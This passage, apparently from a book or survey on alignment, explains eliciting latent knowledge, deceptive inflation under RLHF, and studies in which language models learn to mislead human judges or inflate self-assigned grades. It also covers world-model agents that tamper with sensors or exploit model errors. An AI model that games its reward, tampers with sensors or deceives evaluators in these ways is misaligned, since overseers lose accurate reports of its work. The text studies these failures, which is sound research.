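Designers could try to train the machine to answer questions about its own model without first working out the theory. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu for the Alignment Research Center, explains why this may fail. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system can predict what a camera there will show after any sequence of actions, and it may know that a thief has replaced the diamond and put a picture in front of the camera. The designers want a second component, the reporter, to tell them whether the diamond is still there.

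The designers train the reporter on cases in which people can answer the question themselves. A reporter could learn to answer correctly in at least two ways. A direct translator finds the variable for the diamond in the system's model and reports its value. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the camera and reports that. Both give the same answer whenever the person would be right, so correct training examples can't distinguish them. Their answers differ when the camera misleads people, which is when the designers most need an honest answer.

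Mistakes in the training examples make the problem worse. Suppose the clinic's staff label a store "cold" if the lamp is green and "warm" if it is red, while the machine can tell the true condition from other sensors. In 2% of cases the lamp is green but the store is warm, and in another 4% the lamp is red but the store is cold. A direct translator would therefore disagree with 6% of the labels, while a human simulator would match them all. Training would favour the simulator, even though the translator's answers were always true.

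The report considers many ways to favour the direct translator, such as penalizing reporters that are complicated or slow, and finds a possible counterexample to each. For example, if the machine's model is very different from a person's, translating between them could be more complicated than simulating the person. These counterexamples are worst cases, and the report doesn't claim that ordinary training would always produce a human simulator.

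In the discussion of his follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski argues more generally that feedback that depends only on a system's outputs can't distinguish a model that has learned the intended concept from one that has learned to predict the feedback. Feedback on how the system reaches its answers might work better. He suggests telling the system that some ways of interpreting its goal are wrong, and teaching it to treat all feedback as imperfect evidence of what people want.

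### Judges who see part of the state

Ratings cause a similar problem when a machine learns how to act rather than what to report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and the system learns to produce what they prefer. The paper assumes that these people see only part of what happened and form beliefs about the rest.

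Suppose the staff judge the vaccine store by its lamp and don't know that the machine can wire the lamp. They honestly score the store 97.4 when the lamp is green and 18.2 when it is red. If the designers treat these scores as if the staff had seen everything, the machine learns the following values.

| State of the store and lamp | True value | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, lamp untouched | 100 | 93.5 |
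| Warm, lamp untouched | 0 | 26.1 |
| Cold, lamp wired | 100 | 97.4 |
| Warm, lamp wired | 0 | 97.4 |

A warm store with a wired lamp scores higher than a cold store with an ordinary lamp, so the machine will wire the lamp instead of making a repair. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the machine increases how much the judges overestimate its performance.

They also describe overjustification, in which the machine accepts a real loss to stop the judges from underestimating it. Suppose it knows that the store is cold and can give up 3 points for a better lamp that never shows red when the store is cold. If the staff still score green at 97.4, the machine gets 94.4 instead of 93.5, but the clinic has lost 3 points and the store is no colder. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy with the best expected score is not truly optimal, it must show at least one of these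 two behaviours when compared with an optimal policy.

The designers could correct the scores if they knew how the staff formed their beliefs. Between green and red, the score differs by 79.3 points and the probability of cold differs by 0.793, so the staff must value a cold store 100 points above a warm one. With the corrected scores, the machine would have no reason to wire the lamp.

This correction can't recover distinctions that the staff's beliefs average out. Suppose the staff think that three-quarters of cold stores are chilled and the rest are frozen, whatever the colour of the lamp. If they value chilled and frozen stores at 100 each, an untouched green lamp gets a score of 97.4. If they value chilled stores at 133.3 and frozen ones at 0, the average for a cold store is still 0.75 × 133.3 = 100, and every score is the same as before. A machine that could either chill or freeze the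 vaccines therefore couldn't use the scores to determine whether the choice mattered.

In the language of linear algebra, let $B$ be a matrix with a row for each observation, containing the judge's probability for each state. The feedback depends on the utilities $u$ only through $Bu$. Any set of changes $d$ with $Bd = 0$ therefore leaves it unaffected:

$$B(u + d) = Bu.$$

Here $d$ could add 1 to the value of a chilled store and subtract 3 from that of a frozen one. Lang and colleagues prove a version of this result for whole sequences of states. If the judges' beliefs are known, their feedback determines the value of each sequence up to a constant and differences that average to zero in this way. The value of a sequence must be a sum of rewards for its individual states, which rules out some of these differences, but others can remain however much feedback the machine receives.

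The analysis assumes that the designers know $B$ exactly, which they rarely would. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) relax this assumption. They show that a more flexible model of the judges' beliefs can be enough if it covers the true one, meaning roughly that it can represent every way of valuing behaviour that the true model allows. More flexibility can also create more ambiguity. They tentatively propose adapting large pretrained AI models to imitate human evaluators and using those models' internal representations as a proxy for the evaluators' beliefs. This would again require finding the right variables, this time inside a model of the judge.

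### Experiments with language models

Experiments support the concern that training on ratings can make a system more convincing without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with human feedback, then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge their answers. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and 18 points for programming problems. The judges had little time, so the result may not apply to experts with good tools, but any judge will face a similar limit when a task is too complicated to check fully.

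Other experiments suggest that a model's internal activity can contain correct information that its answers do not. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, 2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the correct answer from the models' internal activity. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

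This is encouraging for the direct translator, since the probes often tracked the truth when the model's own answer was false. But the researchers already knew the correct answers and had created the model's errors with a simple rule. A probe for a much more capable system might have to find variables for things no person could check. High accuracy on checkable questions would not show whether the probe had found the truth or a prediction of what people would believe.

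## How trained agents compute reward from latent states

Some reinforcement-learning agents have a built-in component that, like an external probe, reads the agent's latent state. It predicts reward from that state, and the agent learns to act by maximizing these predictions. This resembles Hibbard's design, in which utility depends on the states of a learned model. But designers usually train the component to match a reward signal that the agent receives, so an objective defined inside the model can still be about the signal.

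### Dreamer's world model

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model and then practise inside it. The third version, DreamerV3, learned over 150 tasks with the same settings, including Atari games, simulated robots and the video game Minecraft. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe how it works. At each step it computes

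$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t).$$

The recurrent state $h_t$ summarises the history up to the last action. The dynamics predictor $p$ uses this summary to give a distribution over a latent code $z_t$ before the agent receives the observation $x_t$. The encoder $q$ then uses both the summary and $x_t$ to give a second distribution. These are learned versions of the two steps of Bayesian filtering. In the vaccine store with daily breakdowns, the first would correspond to the predicted probability of 0.72 for "cold" and the second to 0.961 after a green lamp. Dreamer learns its codes during training without labels such as "cold" or "warm", and a single code may mix the temperature of the store with the colour of the lamp.

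The pair $(h_t, z_t)$ is the model state. A decoder reconstructs the observation from it, and a reward predictor estimates the reward $r_t$. Leaving out a further component that predicts whether the episode will continue, training minimizes roughly

$$-\log p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) \;-\; \log p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big).$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstructions and the second penalizes bad reward predictions. The third measures how far the observation moved the code from the model's prediction. DreamerV3 splits this third term into two parts. One, with a weight of 1, trains the dynamics predictor to match the encoder, and the other, with a weight of 0.1, trains the encoder to produce predictable codes. Neither part has any effect when this divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). Without this limit, the network could make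 its codes perfectly predictable by leaving out all information from the observations.

Apart from these adjustments, the loss is the variational free energy used earlier to measure the fit of an approximate belief, with the reward added as a second observation. The world model learns to predict $r_t$ the same way it learns to predict $x_t$.

### Learning in imagination

Dreamer's policy is a separate network, the actor, which chooses actions from the model state. To train it, Dreamer starts from a recorded situation and uses the actor and the dynamics predictor to generate an imagined trajectory of latent codes, without any new observations. The reward predictor scores each imagined state. Another network, the critic, estimates the total reward that will follow, including rewards beyond the 16 imagined steps.

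The actor maximizes the expected sum of these rewards, with a discount factor of 0.997 per step. If the reward were constant, about 95% of the discounted total would come after the sixteenth step. The actor therefore depends heavily on the critic, which learns mainly from predicted rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, classes this approach as background planning, in which the agent uses its world model to improve the policy during training and then acts without looking ahead.

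In Minecraft, DreamerV3 agents earned rewards for obtaining a sequence of 12 items, ending with a diamond. Every agent found diamonds within 100 million steps, without any recordings of human players. Hafner and colleagues also used 14 tasks to test which parts of the loss mattered most. Performance depended mainly on training the latent state to reconstruct observations, and less on training it to predict reward and value. Dreamer therefore learns its latent states mostly from observations, and the reward predictor then predicts reward from those states.

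### What the reward predictor learns

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the second term of the loss is lowest when the predictor matches the distribution of recorded rewards in each model state $s$. Its average prediction is then

$$\hat u(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_{\text{recorded}} \mid s\,].$$

This is a sensor model for the reward channel. It predicts the channel's reading in each state, whereas a state-based utility function gives the value of the state itself. The two agree only if the channel is accurate, on average, in every state that could affect the agent's choices.

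Suppose a Dreamer agent looks after the vaccine store, and its recorded reward is 100 when the lamp is green and 0 when it is red. Its latent state may distinguish cold stores from warm ones and wired lamps from untouched ones, but its reward predictor will still learn to predict 100 for any store with a wired lamp. The agent will then wire the lamp, like the earlier lamp-valuing agent, even though its latent state accurately tracks the store's temperature.

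Suppose the reward is a function of the observation, $r = \rho(x)$. Because the decoder can reconstruct $x$ from the model state, the reward predictor can learn to compute $\rho$ of the reconstruction. The objective then takes latent states as inputs but ranks outcomes exactly as a utility function on observations would. Hibbard's agent instead values a variable in its model, regardless of what any signal indicates.

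The difference has no practical effect in Minecraft, because the game bases the reward on its own record of what the player has obtained. The agent can't earn the reward for a diamond by making the screen look as if it has one. High scores in such environments show that a reward predictor can work well when the reward channel is reliable, but they give no evidence about what an agent would do if it could interfere with that channel.

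### Dreamer 4

Unlike DreamerV3, which collects new experience throughout training, Dreamer 4 learns only from recordings (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). The recordings cover about 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft and include logs of events such as obtaining an item. The world model first learns to predict the videos. A reward head, the equivalent of DreamerV3's reward predictor, then learns to predict rewards that the researchers derived from the logged events. Finally, the policy trains entirely in imagination while the world model and the reward head stay fixed.

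Over 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% and a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds without practising in the game itself. The result shows that a policy can learn to achieve goals in the actual game by maximizing predicted rewards in imagined states, although it rarely obtained a diamond, the hardest step.

Dreamer 4 is closer to Hibbard's design than DreamerV3 is, because its fixed reward head is a fixed function of latent states. But the variable the head tracks still depends on the recordings. Suppose the clinic's designers label their recordings with an accurate thermometer, and no recording shows a wired lamp. One reward head might respond to the store's temperature and another partly to the lamp. Both could fit the labels well but score a warm store with a wired lamp very differently.

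New experience brings a reward predictor closer to the reward signal, whether or not that signal is right. If the reward came from the thermometer, DreamerV3 could try wiring the lamp, the thermometer would show a warm store, and the predictor would learn to score that state low. Dreamer 4 would never get this correction because its reward head is fixed. If the reward came from the lamp instead, DreamerV3 would learn that wiring it brings high reward, while Dreamer 4's fixed head might happen to keep favouring cold stores.

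### Latent states that do not reconstruct observations

*MuDreamer* (2024), which presents a variant of Dreamer without reconstruction, points out that reconstructing pixels requires the model's hidden state to carry all the information in an observation. Other designs drop this requirement. The best known is MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020. It learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. MuZero encodes recent observations into a hidden state, predicts how that state changes with each action, and searches over sequences of actions before each move. Its training only requires the hidden state to predict rewards, values and the moves that the search will favour. This resembles value equivalence, in which a model only has to produce correct values.

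In the clinic, a camera might show both the lamp and a supplier's name on the vials. If the name never affects reward, MuZero can ignore it, but Dreamer still has to encode it to reconstruct the image. If the designers later learned that one supplier sold counterfeits, they could look for a variable in Dreamer's latent state that represents the supplier and write a new objective that refers to it. MuZero's latent state might not contain such a variable.

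Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed another alternative to reconstruction, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA predicts the encoding of a future observation instead of the observation itself. According to *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey, the aim is to avoid modelling unpredictable noise. V-JEPA 2-AC, which researchers at Meta released in 2025, uses this approach to control robot arms. It has no reward predictor. The user supplies a picture of the desired outcome, and the system searches for the actions $a_{1:T}$ whose predicted result $\hat s_T$ is closest to the encoding of that picture:

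$$\min_{a_{1:T}} \; \big\| \hat s_T(a_{1:T}) - s_{\text{goal}} \big\|_1 .$$

The robot takes the first action, looks again and repeats the search. The objective is a distance between latent states, but the goal is specified by a picture. If the picture shows a green lamp on the vaccine store, a lamp rewired to stay green matches it as well as a lamp that is green because the store is cold. A user can exclude some unwanted solutions by choosing a picture that shows more of the scene, but no picture can distinguish two outcomes that look the same.

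### A cost function built into the agent

LeCun's wider proposal, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), includes a cost module that reads the latent state directly. The agent chooses actions that its world model predicts will lead to low-cost states, where the cost is

$$C(s) = \mathrm{IC}(s) + \mathrm{TC}(s).$$

The intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, such as damage or low energy. Designers fix it in advance, and the agent can't change it by learning. The trainable critic learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The intrinsic cost is closer to a state-based utility than Dreamer's objective is, because designers write it instead of fitting it to a signal.

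Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2023 LessWrong essay that LeCun's proposal leaves the technical alignment problem unsolved. LeCun's paper doesn't explain how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a capable agent behave as people want.

One difficulty is Hibbard's problem: the designers have to write an objective for a model that the agent hasn't learned yet. The vaccine store's designers could wait until the agent has learned its codes, and then train a function to give a high cost to examples they have labelled "warm". But that function would be another reward predictor, only as good as the labels. The agent's own battery level is much easier to include because a dedicated sensor can measure it, but the cost then depends on an observation again.

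The trainable critic adds another source of error. Its prediction of the intrinsic cost that will follow from a plan may be wrong if the plan is unlike anything the agent has tried. The agent may then carry out a plan that its intrinsic cost would have ruled out.

### Policies that exploit a learned model

An agent that trains in imagination can also earn high predicted rewards by finding mistakes in its world model, which researchers call model exploitation. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber measured an early case in *World Models* (2018). They trained an agent inside a learned model of a game where monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives. A setting called temperature controlled how random the model's predictions were.

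| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, where the model was least random, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing. It survived in the model for almost the whole time allowed, but in the real game it did no better than a random policy, which scored 210. More randomness made the model harder to exploit, and the agent then learned to dodge real fireballs. Too much randomness made the imagined game too difficult to learn from.

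A model that is accurate on average can still mislead an agent that uses it to search for good plans. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that are each truly worth 80, and the model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The plan that looks best will be the one with the largest positive error, and on average it will appear to be worth about 92.5.

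*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely when higher rewards follow them. The paper shows that random reward noise with a mean of zero does not bias the algorithm's updates during training, and that the variability it adds shrinks as the agent gathers more imagined trajectories. An error in a fixed world model doesn't shrink in this way, because the model repeats it every time the agent uses the same plan.

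*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the world follows transition model $T$. Two transition models $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

The misled agent from earlier fits this definition. Its model predicted that wiring the lamp would cool the store and therefore ranks that plan first, although looking at the lamp and making repairs when it is red is the better plan.

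The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable if the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, unless the model ranks every policy correctly or gives them all the same value. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. However, a model counts as exploitable even if it only ranks two terrible policies, or two nearly equal ones, in the wrong order, so exploitability in this sense is not always a serious problem. The paper therefore defines a relaxed version of exploitability and derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid it.

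*Dream-MPC* (2026), which describes a method for planning in a learned latent model, compares predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. The differences were small over ten episodes for each of three training runs. The paper suggests that a short planning horizon and replanning at every step helped keep them small. This result comes from a single task with an accurate model, so it doesn't show that longer plans in harder environments would be equally safe.

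Dreamer 4 uses a penalty to keep its policy close to the behaviour in the recordings, where the world model has more data. Half of the training sequences show players completing a task. Hafner and colleagues don't use this half to teach the model how the game works, because it might learn to predict success too often. They also prevent information about the current task from reaching the model's predictions. Otherwise, the model could learn to predict a diamond because the agent was looking for one.

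Designers can also repair the world model. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze in which an imagined agent reaches its goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. A person asked which trajectory does the task better may choose the shorter one and so reinforce the error. The method instead has people judge which trajectory is more realistic and uses their answers to correct the world model, concentrating on situations where the model is least certain.

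In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of moves the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%. Comparisons from randomly chosen situations raised it to only 93.2%. A program with access to the true rules made the judgements, so the experiments don't show how well people would do. The experiments also measured only the model's accuracy, not whether a policy trained in it stopped exploiting its errors.

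### Language models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested agents that could control the reward signal directly. They distinguish the implemented reward $\tilde R(o)$, which depends on an observation, from the intended reward $R^*(s)$, which depends on the hidden state. Suppose the agent can always manipulate the signal to guarantee the maximum observed reward of 1, and no honest action earns more than $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. Manipulation is then better by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, however much the agent values future rewards. The proof is short because the assumptions already guarantee that manipulation earns the maximum reward.

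Their experiment trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, and there were three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

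On summarization, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in the Control condition. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Inflation on summaries reached about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where the grade did not affect the reward, so linking the grade to the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation. On film reviews, inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

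The comparison between the Honest and Selfgrade conditions is informative because the models received the same instructions in both. The size of the inflation is harder to interpret because the external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording with a reference summary, so even a good summary can score far below 1. The models didn't need to understand the reward channel to inflate their grades. Africa and Ting trained them with REINFORCE, which made high grades more common because they received more reward. The Selfgrade reward didn't depend on the answer, so training didn't favor better answers. Africa and Ting note that they tested only two fairly small models and one very simple form of manipulation.

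### Needs that an agent can reset

In the self-grading experiment, cheating was the best policy for the reward that the models received. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a reward for which abandoning the task was not the best policy. The agents had three internal needs, to see new views, pick up an object and open a door. Each need $h_k$ was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5, grew slowly and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. The agent's total drive was $D = \sum_k h_k^2$, and it earned a reward whenever the drive fell. Over an episode, these rewards add up to

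$$\sum_t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_{\text{start}} - D_{\text{end}} \le 0.75.$$

The limit is 0.75 because the drive starts at 0.75 and can't end below zero. The agent also received up to 1 point for completing the real task, with a small deduction for time. In the main task, it had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid.

Metoyer gave some agents an extra option that reset all their needs to zero. In a task with a key and a locked door, 71 of 80 training runs learned the task without this option, but only 2 of 80 did with it. Agents with the option kept their internal needs low and collected over 90% of the available relief, but they rarely opened the door. In a second task with a key and a locked door, 20 of 20 runs learned the task without the option and 0 of 20 did with it.

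The reward didn't favour this behaviour. On each of 200 layouts of the first task, an agent could earn at least 1.46 points after discounting by resetting its needs once or twice and then completing the task. The trained agents typically earned about 0.7. Someone looking only at the incentives would have predicted that the agents would both reset their needs and complete the task.

The agents' choices stayed close to random, and when their needs grew slowly, they pressed the reset less often than chance. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that PPO, the standard learning algorithm in the experiment, failed to learn the task, not that it learned to tamper. PPO may have failed because an agent acting almost at random already resets its needs often enough to collect most of the relief, and these frequent small rewards obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer has not tested this explanation.

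Charging the agent for each reset restored the task. The table shows results from the version with slowly growing needs.

| Cost per reset | Runs that learned the task | Resets per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0 |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | 0.0 |

Metoyer had expected only 3 of 20 runs to succeed at a cost of 0.1, and no experiment tested a cost between 0.01 and 0.1. In the same settings, the internal reward helped when the agent could satisfy its needs only by acting in the grid. With the task reward alone, 11 of 20 runs succeeded. Adding the internal reward raised this to 20, and adding the reset as well lowered it to 1.

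The experiment used two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm with mostly fixed settings. One of those settings controls how strongly the algorithm encourages random behaviour, which could matter a great deal for agents whose choices were nearly random. After the experiments, Metoyer calculated the best achievable rewards by assuming an agent that sees the whole grid, but the trained agents saw only a small part of it.

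The language models and grid-world agents in the two experiments learned from rewards they had already received, and none of them planned with a world model. A Dreamer agent could predict the effects of a reset before choosing one, so it might discover that resetting its needs and completing the task earns more reward than resetting alone. In Africa and Ting's Selfgrade condition, this ability would only help the agent learn sooner to give itself full marks.
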